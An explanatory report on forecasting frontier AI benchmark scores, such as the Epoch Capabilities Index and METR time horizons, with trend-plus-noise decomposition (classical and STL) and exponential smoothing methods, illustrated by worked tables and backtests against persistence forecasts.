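# Can trend-plus-noise decomposition and exponential smoothing forecast frontier AI benchmark scores?

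## The question and the terms it uses

Exponential smoothing and trend-plus-noise decomposition are statistical methods for forecasting a series of numbers from its own past. Decomposition splits the series into a steady trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and random noise. Exponential smoothing forecasts the next value from a weighted average of earlier values that gives the newest values the most weight. Businesses and governments have long used both to forecast sales, stock levels and electricity demand, which are measured every week or month and fluctuate around a slowly changing trend.

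Developers and outside researchers score AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A frontier series is the best score any released model has reached, recorded over time. The question is whether smoothing and decomposition can forecast such a series a few months to a year ahead. Forecasting is hard when random variation in the scores is larger than the underlying progress.

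Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, keeps a frontier series on a scale of its own, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its data of 1 September 2026 include these records:

| Release date | Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.19 | 120.78 to 130.06 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | none (fixed point of the scale) |
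| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 140.92 to 143.72 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | none (fixed point of the scale) |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 159.33 to 165.76 |

The full series from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 has eighteen records. It moves in steps because the frontier stays flat until a model beats it. Nearly a year passed between GPT-4 and the next record, which was only 0.32 points higher. In spring 2025, two records came sixteen days apart. The series has kept rising since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

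### Two measures of capability

The ECI exists because single benchmarks wear out. Once the best models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer tell them apart, and a series of its scores goes flat whatever the models are doing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, get round this by stitching many benchmarks together. They give each model one capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, k, and they assume that

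expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steepness sets how fast the expected score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares a shallow benchmark (WeirdML) with a steep one (ARC-AGI), both with a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Fitting the formula to all the results at once yields a capability number for every model, including models that never took the same tests. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

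Ho and colleagues grant that a single number cannot really capture a model's abilities, and say they chose it for simplicity. The choice has some support, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Because all the scores are fitted together, new results can also change the scores of old models. Published scores have also differed over time. Lee put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Bogaart and colleagues later put it at 169.

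The second measure has a more natural unit, time. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures how long a task a model can handle, based on the time a skilled person needs for it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, ranging from one-second choices to jobs of about 30 hours. They timed people on most of them and ran 13 AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they then fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the human working time. The METR time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, it was around 50 minutes.

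METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone, and that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

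Researchers plot the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Starting from 50 minutes, growth at that pace adds 50 minutes in the first seven months, 100 in the next seven and 200 in the seven after that, so a method that adds a fixed number of minutes per month soon falls behind. On a log scale each doubling is the same size, and the series becomes a straight line. The log scale also makes the error bars symmetrical. METR (2026) describes them as historically a factor of about two in each direction, so a horizon of four hours might be two or eight.

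The two measures have a roughly linear relationship when the time horizon is on a log scale. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the relation between their capability number and the log of the horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 is a perfect fit). When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points on it corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon.

### The vocabulary of forecasting

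Forecasters treat each observed value in a series as a sum of components. The *level* is the estimated current value without the noise. The *trend*, or slope, is the estimated change in the level from one period to the next. A *seasonal component* is a pattern that repeats with a fixed period, as electricity demand does every winter. In AI, it might be a burst of releases at the same time each year. The rest is the *random component*, or noise, which comes partly from the test and partly from real differences between one model and the next.

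In Epoch AI's figures, a straight line through the ECI records since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year, so the trend is a little under 1.2 points a month. The line is at about 141.0 on the day OpenAI released o1, and o1 scored about 1.6 points above it. GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, scored about 2.2 points below the line. If the line is the level, those two gaps belong to the random component.

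The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a forecast is made, and is unrelated to the METR time horizon. A *backtest* checks a method on historical data by forecasting from the data available up to some past date, comparing the forecast with what followed, then moving the date forward and repeating. The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the forecast errors, regardless of direction.

The simplest baseline that a forecasting method should beat is the *persistence forecast*, which predicts that the next value will be the same as the last one observed. The ECI record was 142.67 at the end of 2024, and 147.51, 155.07 and 162.48 at half-year intervals after that. Persistence forecasts made six months ahead would have missed by 4.84, 7.56 and 7.41 points, a mean absolute error of 6.6. All three would have been too low, as any miss must be, because a record cannot fall unless someone revises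 the scores. (These are the scores as of September 2026; a strict backtest would use those Epoch AI had published at each forecast date.) In the second half of 2023, however, no model beat GPT-4, so a persistence forecast would have been exactly right.

### The case for smoothing

The argument for using these methods on frontier scores has four premises.

1. The scores consist of a level that follows a trend, plus a random part that averages out.
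2. The trend changes slowly compared with the forecast horizon.
3. There are enough comparable observations to estimate the level and the trend.
4. A forecast of the score says something about capability.

If all of them hold, a smoothed average estimates the frontier more accurately than the latest score does, extending the trend shows roughly where the frontier will be in a few months, and the answer is useful.

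The gain comes from averaging, which partly cancels random errors when they are independent and as likely to be high as low. The average of four readings has half the typical error of one, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. Errors that all go in the same direction do not cancel, however many readings there are, so the first premise needs the random part to average out, not just to exist.

The drawback of averaging is that a smoothed trend blends recent and older growth, so it lags for a while after a sudden change in pace. Small and gradual changes do little harm to a six-month forecast. A larger change came in late 2024, when ECI growth picked up with the arrival of reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer). The second premise requires changes like this to be rare.

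The third premise concerns the number of records and whether they are comparable. Eighteen records in a little over three years is a short series compared with the monthly sales figures that statisticians designed these methods for. An average of scores makes sense only if they all measure the same thing in the same way, but the measures change over time. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. In November, Epoch AI adopted a new statistical method for the ECI that moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

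The last premise is about what benchmark scores mean. Even an exact forecast of the ECI would leave open what the models will be able to do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation sets for an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. No forecasting method can settle whether a higher score brings a model closer to such a standard.

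### What would make a forecast usable

Several groups can use forecasts over months rather than decades. Kwa and colleagues point out that many leading AI developers have committed to letting measures of specific capabilities determine which safeguards their systems need. Such a laboratory wants to know whether its next model is likely to cross a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Some already track an index for such purposes. According to the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its own version of the ECI in risk evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview.

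Evaluators have to build new tests before models become too capable for the old ones. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A single evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, not counting the time needed to write harder tasks. A regulator who writes a test score into a rule needs to know whether models will exceed that score before the rule takes effect.

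For all of them, a usable forecast must have a smaller mean absolute error than persistence over the same dates and forecast horizon. This is easier in some periods than in others. When the frontier rises seven points in half a year, almost any method that predicts some growth will beat persistence, but in a quiet stretch like late 2023, predicting that growth makes a forecast worse than persistence.

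The forecast must also come with an honest interval, a range that contains the outcome as often as the forecaster says it will. About nine in ten 90% intervals should contain the true value. The intervals should also be narrow enough to guide a decision. A range from 100 to 300 ECI points would always contain the score but would help nobody. Epoch AI's line through the records up to June 2026, extended to 12 November, gives 168.0 for the next record-setting model, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Claude Fable 5.2 came out three days before that date and scored 174, just below the top of the range. This single result is consistent with both an honest interval and one that is too narrow, and it would take a long run of forecasts to tell which it was.

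## How decomposition separates trend, season and noise

Decomposition is the older of the two methods. According to the statistician Dagum, seventeenth-century astronomers used the idea to calculate planetary orbits, and Persons first stated its assumptions explicitly in 1919. Persons saw an economic series as a mixture of a long-term tendency, a business cycle, a seasonal movement within each year and a residue. Most methods today include the business cycle in the trend, which leaves trend, season and a random component that textbooks call the remainder. Here "trend" means the smoothed level at every date, not just its slope.

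### Classical decomposition

The additive version treats each observation as a sum,

y = T + S + R,

where y is the observed value, T the trend, S the seasonal component and R the remainder. The analyst sees only y and has to estimate the other three. The table below does this for three years of invented quarterly figures.

| Quarter | Observed | Trend | Observed minus trend | Season | Remainder |
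|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, Q1 | 105 | – | – | 3 | – |
| Year 1, Q2 | 101 | – | – | −1 | – |
| Year 1, Q3 | 98 | 104 | −6 | −4 | −2 |
| Year 1, Q4 | 110 | 105.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Year 2, Q1 | 109 | 108 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Year 2, Q2 | 109 | 110 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Year 2, Q3 | 110 | 112 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Year 2, Q4 | 114 | 114.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| Year 3, Q1 | 121 | 116 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Year 3, Q2 | 117 | 118 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
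| Year 3, Q3 | 114 | – | – | −4 | – |
| Year 3, Q4 | 126 | – | – | 2 | – |

The trend comes first, from a moving average. An average over four quarters contains each season once, so the seasonal highs and lows cancel. Four is an even number, which puts the middle of the average between two quarters, and the usual remedy is to average two neighbouring four-quarter averages. That amounts to using five quarters and giving the two outer ones half weight. For the third quarter of year 1,

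T = (½ × 105 + 101 + 98 + 110 + ½ × 109) / 4 = 104.

Subtracting the trend from the observed value leaves 98 − 104 = −6. *Classical decomposition* describes the next step as averaging these differences for each season. The two third quarters that have a trend estimate give −6 and −2, so the third-quarter figure is −4. The analyst then shifts the four seasonal figures so that they add up to zero, which these already do. The remainder is whatever trend and season do not account for, here −6 − (−4) = −2.

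The lecture notes *Time Series Decomposition* give the reasoning behind the moving average. The trend changes slowly within the window, so its average is close to its middle value. The seasonal figures sum to zero, and the random part averages out to roughly nothing. The seasonal step also relies on averaging, and Economics Network's *Time Series Decomposition* calls the assumption that this removes the noise "dramatic". The noise cancels exactly in the table only because the numbers are invented. In real data, an average of two values still has about 70% of the typical error of a single value. With only two years of data, each seasonal figure would come from a single difference. The analyst would then count all the noise as seasonal, leaving the same small constant as the remainder in every quarter.

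The multiplicative version, y = T × S × R, follows the same steps but divides instead of subtracting. The first quarters of years 2 and 3 give 109/108 = 1.009 and 121/116 = 1.043, an average of 1.026, so first quarters run about 2.6% above trend. OTexts' *Time series components*, part of a forecasting textbook, recommends the additive form when fluctuations stay the same size as the series grows, and the multiplicative form when they grow in proportion to it. The additive form suits the ECI, since its points are meant to be worth the same anywhere on the scale. The METR time horizon fits the multiplicative form better, because its error bars are a factor of about two at any horizon. Taking logarithms of a multiplicative series allows the additive form to be used.

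### STL

The classical method assumes the same seasonal pattern every year, produces no trend estimate at either end of the series, and gives outliers the same weight as other values. In 1990, Cleveland and co-authors published an alternative called STL (seasonal-trend decomposition using loess).

Loess is a form of local regression. For each date, it takes the nearest observations, weights them by closeness, fits a line through them and reads off the line's value at that date. The window is the number of observations used in each fit. The usual weight is (1 − u³)³, where u is an observation's distance from the date as a fraction of the distance to the window's edge. An observation halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and one at the edge gets zero.

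STL estimates trend and season in turn, using each to improve the other. *Correlation recurrent units* (2022), a paper on neural networks for time series, sets out this inner loop in six steps:

1. Subtract the current estimate of the trend from the data. On the first pass the estimate is zero.
2. Take all the first quarters as a short series of their own and smooth it with loess. Do the same for the other quarters.
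3. Run moving averages and another loess over the result, to catch any slow movement that belongs to the trend.
4. Subtract that slow movement. What is left is the seasonal component.
5. Subtract the seasonal component from the original data.
6. Smooth the result with loess to get a new trend, and return to step 1.

An outer loop reduces the influence of outliers. After the inner loop, it computes the remainders and gives observations with large remainders less weight on the next pass. In Cleveland and co-authors' design, an observation whose remainder is more than six times the median size gets no weight. RDocumentation, a guide to the R statistical software, lists two as the usual number of inner passes. For robust fitting, which uses the outer loop, *Time Series Methods and Ensemble Models to Nowcast Dengue* (2020) uses the recommended one inner pass and 15 outer passes. Robust fitting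 protects the trend from an unusual score, but on a frontier series it can also reduce the weight of the first model in a period of faster progress.

The user chooses six settings: the length of the season, two loop counts, and three windows, for the season, the trend and the filter in step 3. The filter window has a standard value, just over one seasonal cycle, which keeps the trend and the season from both fitting the same variation. The seasonal window is measured in years, and a narrow one lets the seasonal pattern change quickly. *STL decomposition* notes that this window has no default in R, where an infinite window makes the season identical every year. The Python library statsmodels defaults to seven, but its guide *Setting the seasonal value in STL* says most applications need a different value. Seven years is twice the length of the whole ECI series. Cleveland and co-authors used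 atmospheric carbon dioxide as their example, and statsmodels' *Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS (STL)* reproduces it with 348 monthly values from 1959 to 1987.

### How the window changes the noise

The trend window is the number of observations used to estimate each point of the trend, and its width largely determines how much of a series is treated as noise. If the window is one observation wide, the trend reproduces the data and leaves no noise. A moving average as wide as the whole series gives a flat trend, so even steady growth counts as noise. The data can't show which width between these extremes is right, because trend and noise add up to the same scores at every width.

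The effect is large on real AI scores. A simple centred average can be used to estimate the trend in the ECI record at the end of each quarter from March 2023 to June 2026, using Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. Over the eight quarters from late 2023 to September 2025, for which both windows give a trend, the average size of the remainder is 0.6 points with a three-quarter window and 1.9 with a seven-quarter window. Seven is also the trend window that the defaults in R Documentation's *stl* produce for quarterly data with a fixed season. The frontier rose by about 3.4 points a quarter over the period, so an analyst could report growth of more than five times the noise or less than twice the noise from the same scores, depending on the window.

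Most of the gap comes from early 2024. The wide window averages the flat quarters of 2023 with the rapid gains of late 2024, which puts its trend 4.1 points above the actual record for March 2024. That difference is counted as noise, but it is a change of pace that the wide window smoothed away. Saying that the random component dominates a frontier series therefore means little unless the window width is also reported.

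Researchers in other fields face the same difficulty. *Impacts of California Proposition 47 on Crime in Santa Monica, CA* (2020), which looked for a change in crime after the law changed, ran STL with several trend windows and calls the window's role fundamental. A conclusion that holds across a range of windows is more trustworthy than one that depends on a particular setting. The choice of method is another possible source of disagreement. Dokumentov and Hyndman (2020), in *STR*, describe a field with many methods, in which statistical agencies use one family of procedures, the Bank of Spain developed another, and STL is popular elsewhere partly because R includes it.

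The remainder contains only random noise if trend and season have captured everything systematic, according to the textbook chapter *Time series decomposition*. In AI scores, it combines measurement noise with variation between releases, and decomposition cannot distinguish a lucky test result from an unusually good model. Separating them requires other evidence, such as repeated runs of the same model.

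### The newest values

A centred average needs data on both sides of a date, so the trend in the invented series stops two quarters before the end. On the quarterly ECI series to June 2026, it stops at December 2025, so the four records set in 2026 have no trend estimate. With monthly data and a yearly season, the last six months have no trend estimate. A forecaster looking six months ahead must first extend the trend over those missing six months.

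STL estimates the trend at the last date from past observations alone, which makes the estimate less certain. Suppose a straight line is fitted to seven equally weighted observations with independent noise. In the middle of the window, the typical error of the fitted value is 0.38 times the noise in one observation. At the end it is 0.68 times, or 80% larger. Two periods beyond the end it is 1.02 times, so the projected line is about as uncertain as a single observation, even before adding the noise in the next score. Loess weights change the figures, but the error still grows towards the edge.

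New data can also substantially revise the newest estimates. A line through the seven quarters up to September 2024 puts the ECI trend at 132.5 on that date, with a slope of 1.4 points a quarter. A line through the seven quarters centred on September 2024, which requires data up to June 2025, gives 136.3 and a slope of 4.0. Much of the revision reflects the arrival of reasoning models, which no method could have predicted from the earlier scores, although forecasters most need the slope at such times.

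National statistical offices take special care with unusual values at the end of a series. To classify an extreme value, Statistics Finland uses theory from the subject concerned as well as the data. The frontier series posed a similar problem in November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored six points above Epoch AI's extended line. The score may reflect a faster pace of progress or one exceptionally strong release. Until more models are released, evidence for either explanation has to come from outside the series, such as information about how the developer trained the model.

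### From components to a forecast

Even a perfect decomposition covers only the observed data. OTexts' *Forecasting with decomposition* describes the technique as mainly a tool for studying the past. To forecast, the analyst projects each component separately and adds the results. The seasonal forecast usually repeats the last year of the seasonal component. For the rest of the series, the analyst can use any non-seasonal method, but the choice greatly affects the forecast.

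In the invented series, the last value is 126 and the fourth-quarter seasonal effect is 2, so the seasonally adjusted value is 124. One forecaster holds it at 124 and adds the first-quarter effect of 3, which gives 127 for the first quarter of both year 4 and year 5. Another also extends the average rise of 2 points a quarter and gets 129 and 137 for the same two quarters. Both forecasters use the same table, but their forecasts differ by ten points five quarters ahead.

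*Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022) takes a third approach, leaving out the remainder and extending the trend and season with loess. This assumes that future noise will average zero, which is reasonable for a central forecast but does not provide a margin of error. The intervals in the OTexts example include uncertainty in the seasonally adjusted series but ignore uncertainty in the seasonal component, on the grounds that it is much smaller. This is unsafe with two or three years of data, because each seasonal estimate is based on only two or three values.

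### Is there a season in AI scores?

Decomposition software will produce a seasonal component for any series that is long enough. ArcGIS's *Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS* cautions that the results are meaningful only if the series has a recurring pattern. A frontier series cannot dip and recover as retail sales do, so any seasonal pattern would have to appear as faster growth at some times of year than at others.

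The 18 records in Epoch AI's table run from 14 March 2023 to 9 June 2026, with no more by the end of August. March, April and June have three records each, February and December have two each, and May, August, September, October and November have one each. January and July have none. The period from March 2023 to August 2026 includes each month from March to August four times and every other month three times, which the second column of the table takes into account.

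| Quarter | Months covered | Records | ECI points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 10 | 5 | 5.8 |
| April–June | 12 | 7 | 10.3 |
| July–September | 11 | 2 | 9.1 |
| October–December | 9 | 4 | 11.1 |

(GPT-4 counts as a record but adds no points, because the series starts with it.)

More records fell in spring than in summer, but the difference could easily be chance. If 18 records fell at random over the months covered, a spread at least this uneven would occur roughly half the time. The two summer records also added nearly as many points as the seven in the second quarter, mainly because o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, raised the frontier by 6.6 points in September 2024. No record fell in July, but Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, missed one by 0.9 points, well within the uncertainty of either score.

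A seasonal model will nevertheless run on data like these. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, calculated the fewest observations that several types of model need. For seasonal exponential smoothing, the minimum is nine quarters or 17 months, as the textbook chapter *Know your time series* reports. The quarterly model has eight unknowns: a starting level and slope, three seasonal figures (the fourth follows because they sum to zero) and three smoothing weights. Fitting eight unknowns takes at least nine observations. The ECI series has 14 complete quarters, so it meets the minimum. Hyndman and Kostenko stress, however, that the minimum does not ensure an adequate estimate of the season, and that noisier data require more observations, with no simple rule for how many more. Makers of statistical software tend to recommend more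 data. Minitab's *Enter your data for Winters' Method*, for example, recommends four to five full seasonal cycles.

Running the classical method on the 14 quarter-end ECI records produces a seasonal pattern that comes almost entirely from 2024. The pattern puts the frontier about 1.0 point above trend in fourth quarters and 0.7 below in second quarters. In 2024 the four quarters were −2.0, −1.9, +0.4 and +2.0 points from the trend, and in 2025 they were +0.1, −0.2, −1.0 and +0.4. Progress was slow in early 2024 and fast after September, and the moving average smoothed over that change. The seasonal averages therefore treat a one-time change of pace as if it happened every year, and a forecast that used them would add about a point to every future December.

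This is the typical mistake with short series. *Know your time series* puts the risk of detecting a season that does not exist much higher than the risk of missing a real one when data are scarce. Evidence from other short series also favours leaving the season out. In *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Hyndman let software choose a model for each of 144 series from a well-known forecasting competition, all with fewer than 20 observations. It chose models with at most one parameter for 127 of them. A quarterly season alone takes three parameters, and a monthly one takes 11. Hyndman (2018) suggests describing the season in short seasonal series with a few sine and cosine waves, which can take fewer parameters because each sine-cosine pair needs only two, whatever the length of the season. That reduces the estimation error, but a smooth wave fitted to 2024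 would pick up the same bend.

A yearly rhythm may still exist, because companies plan launches around conferences, budgets and holidays. Google released a Gemini model at its annual developer conference in mid-May in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI set records in December of 2024 and 2025. But none of the three Gemini models set a record. The nearest thing to a conference effect on the frontier is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released the day before Google's 2024 event. Records can be irregular even when launches are regular, because a record also depends on how good the model is and on what rivals have already released.

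A seasonal pattern would also have to be strong to matter. Suppose developers release their best models a month early to beat the December holidays. Record scores have risen by about 1.2 ECI points a month since September 2024, so the effect would be about 1.2 points. The records scatter around Epoch AI's trend line by about the same amount, so an estimate averaged over two Decembers would have a typical error of 0.8 points. Reducing that error to half a point would take about six years of data, and the pattern would have to stay the same throughout. A non-seasonal method loses very little accuracy in forecasts a few months to a year ahead.

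## How exponential smoothing makes a forecast

Exponential smoothing is a common way to make forecasts, which decomposition alone cannot do. It keeps a running estimate of the level and corrects it whenever a new value arrives. Fuller versions do the same for the trend and the seasonal pattern. According to Gardner's (2006) review, *Exponential smoothing*, Robert Brown devised the basic version to track submarines while he was an analyst for the US Navy during the Second World War. The Navy adopted it for its inventories in the 1950s because it needed less stored data than a moving average. Charles Holt independently developed versions for trend and seasonal patterns, and Peter Winters tested them on real data in 1960.

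### Simple exponential smoothing

The simplest version estimates only the level:

eₜ = yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

Here yₜ is the value observed in period t, ℓₜ₋₁ is the level estimated one period earlier, eₜ is the error of the latest forecast, and α is the smoothing weight. The forecast for every future period is the current level, ℓₜ. The level equals the latest observation when α = 1, which gives the persistence forecast, and stays at its starting value when α = 0.

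The table applies the formula to four invented quarterly scores, with α = 0.5 and a starting level of 100.

| Quarter | Score | Forecast | Error | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.0 | 100.0 | 4.0 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 103.2 | 102.0 | 1.2 | 102.6 |
| 3 | 110.2 | 102.6 | 7.6 | 106.4 |
| 4 | 108.6 | 106.4 | 2.2 | 107.5 |

In the first quarter the score is 4 points above the forecast, so the level rises by half of that, to 102. After the fourth quarter, the forecast for every later quarter is 107.5.

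The level is a weighted average of all the scores so far. Replacing each earlier level with its own formula gives

ℓₜ = αyₜ + α(1 − α)yₜ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²yₜ₋₂ + … + (1 − α)ᵗℓ₀.

A score that is k periods old therefore has a weight of α(1 − α)ᵏ. In the example, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 from newest to oldest, and the starting level has the remaining 0.0625. The method is called exponential because the weights shrink by a constant factor each period. A small α spreads the weight over more scores and averages out more noise, but in a short series it leaves a lot of weight on the starting level. If α is 0.1, the starting level still has 23% of the weight after 14 quarters, the length of the quarterly ECI series.

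These formulas assume equally spaced observations, but AI companies release models at irregular intervals. Gardner describes a fix by Wright, who weights each observation by its actual age. With α = 0.5 per quarter, a score that arrives after a half-year gap gets two-thirds of the weight instead of half, because the earlier scores are older and so count for less.

### The lag behind a rising series

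All four errors in the table are positive, since an average of past values falls behind a series that keeps rising. Suppose the scores rise by exactly b points a period, without noise. After a while the error settles at a constant size, and the level then also rises by b a period. The level moves only through the correction αe, so αe = b, and

e = b / α.

With growth of 2 points a quarter and α = 0.5, each one-quarter forecast is 4 points too low, and each further quarter ahead adds 2 points to the error. The ECI has grown about 3.5 points a quarter since September 2024. At that pace, the same method's year-ahead forecast would be 17.5 points too low, while a persistence forecast would be 14 points too low.

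In many series, smoothing can reduce noise enough to make up for its lag, but on a frontier series simple smoothing can never beat persistence, however noisy the scores are, unless the starting level is too high or someone revises the scores. The latest value in a frontier series is its highest, so an average of past values can't exceed it, and the next record can't be below it.

### Adding a trend

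Holt's method removes this lag by estimating the trend as well:

eₜ = yₜ − (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + αβeₜ

Here bₜ is the trend and β is its smoothing weight. The forecast h periods ahead is ℓₜ + hbₜ, a straight line from the current level. An error e moves the level by αe beyond the expected growth and changes the trend by a fraction β of that amount, or αβe. Some textbooks and programs write the product αβ as a single β, so β values from different sources may not be comparable.

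The next table uses the same four scores, with α = 0.5, β = 0.2, a starting level of 100 and a starting trend of 2.

| Quarter | Score | Forecast | Error | New level | New trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.0 | 102.0 | 2.0 | 103.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 103.2 | 105.2 | −2.0 | 104.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 110.2 | 106.2 | 4.0 | 108.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 108.6 | 110.6 | −2.0 | 109.6 | 2.2 |

In the third quarter, for example, the forecast is 104.2 + 2.0 = 106.2. The actual score is 4 points higher, so the level becomes 106.2 + 2 = 108.2 and the trend rises by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, to 2.4. Some errors are now positive and others negative. After the fourth quarter, the forecast is 111.8 for the next quarter and 118.4 for a year ahead, which is 10.9 points above the forecast from simple smoothing.

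Holt's method still lags behind a series that accelerates. If the true slope grows by c points every period, the estimated trend must also grow by c, so the error settles at c / (αβ). With the weights above, that is ten times c. Holt's method would lag behind a steadily doubling METR time horizon measured in minutes, but not one measured on a log scale.

### Damping the trend

A straight line assumes that growth will continue forever. In the 1980s Gardner directed operations analysis for the Navy, and Gardner recalls worrying about forecasts that were too high and left it with too many spare parts. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, dealt with this by adding a damping factor φ, normally between 0 and 1, to Holt's method:

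eₜ = yₜ − (ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁)

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁ + αeₜ

bₜ = φbₜ₋₁ + αβeₜ

The forecast h periods ahead is ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₜ. With φ = 1 this is Holt's method, and with φ = 0 it is simple exponential smoothing. When φ is between 0 and 1, each further period adds less growth than the one before, and the forecast levels off at ℓₜ + bₜφ/(1 − φ).

With the table's level of 109.6 and trend of 2.2, and φ = 0.8, the damped forecasts for the next four quarters are 111.4, 112.8, 113.9 and 114.8, while Holt's method gives 111.8, 114.0, 116.2 and 118.4. The damped forecast never rises above 118.4, the value Holt's method reaches after one year.

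Gardner and McKenzie (2010) derive the damped method from a model in which the current trend continues each period with probability φ, so the damping factor measures how persistent the trend is. The expected growth i periods from now is φⁱ times today's trend, and adding up those amounts gives the damped forecast. At φ = 0.8, the trend has a one-in-five chance of ending each quarter and lasts four more quarters on average. Choosing φ for a frontier series therefore means judging how often its pace changes.

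### Adding a season

The additive Holt-Winters method adds a seasonal figure for each quarter or month. If m is the number of periods in a year,

eₜ = yₜ − (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋ₘ)

sₜ = sₜ₋ₘ + γ(1 − α)eₜ,

where sₜ₋ₘ is the figure for the same season a year ago and γ is its smoothing weight. Level and trend follow Holt's formulas, using the new error. The forecast is ℓₜ + hbₜ plus the latest figure for the season in question. SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* includes the factor (1 − α) because the season can only learn from the part of the error that the level has not already absorbed.

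Suppose the seasonal figure for first quarters is 3 and γ is 0.3. After the fourth quarter, the forecast for the next quarter is 109.6 + 2.2 + 3 = 114.8. If the score is 116.8, the error is 2, the level becomes 112.8, the trend becomes 2.4 and the first-quarter figure becomes 3.3. That figure stays unchanged until the next first quarter, so the method corrects each seasonal figure only three or four times in 14 quarters.

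Setting γ to zero keeps the starting seasonal values in every forecast, so it does not remove the season from the model. Chatfield (1978), in *The Holt-Winters Forecasting Procedure*, points out that these values reflect only random variation when the data have no season. One of Chatfield's examples, the number of television licences, lost its small seasonal pattern after four or five years. Dropping the season from the model more than halved the mean squared error of the later forecasts.

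### The statistical models behind the formulas

The formulas give a single number as a forecast. To attach a probability to it, statisticians need a model of how the data arise. Hyndman and co-authors (2002) built on earlier work by Ord, Koehler and Snyder to provide one for each smoothing method in a common family. For simple smoothing, OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* writes it as

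yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + αεₜ,

where the errors εₜ are independent, follow a normal distribution around zero and have the same variance σ² in every period. This is a state-space model: one equation describes the observed score, and the other describes the unobserved state, here the level. The same surprise appears in both equations, and α is the share of it that lasts. With α = 0.5, a score 4 points above the forecast raises all later expected scores by 2 points. A second version makes the errors proportional to the level, which leaves the forecasts the same for given weights but changes their intervals.

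In an older model, which Muth studied in 1960, the true level moves at random from period to period, and each observation adds separate noise. Simple smoothing also gives the best forecast for this model, and the ratio of the two variances determines the best α. This model is closer to the question about AI scores because it separates real changes in the frontier from noise.

The smoothing methods also correspond to ARIMA models, a broad class that describes a series through its own past values, past errors and period-to-period changes. An ARIMA(p, d, q) model uses p past values and q past errors, after replacing the series with its changes d times. Subtracting one observation from the next in the state-space model gives

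yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = εₜ − (1 − α)εₜ₋₁,

which is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model. Holt's method corresponds to an ARIMA(0,2,2) model and the damped trend to an ARIMA(1,1,2).

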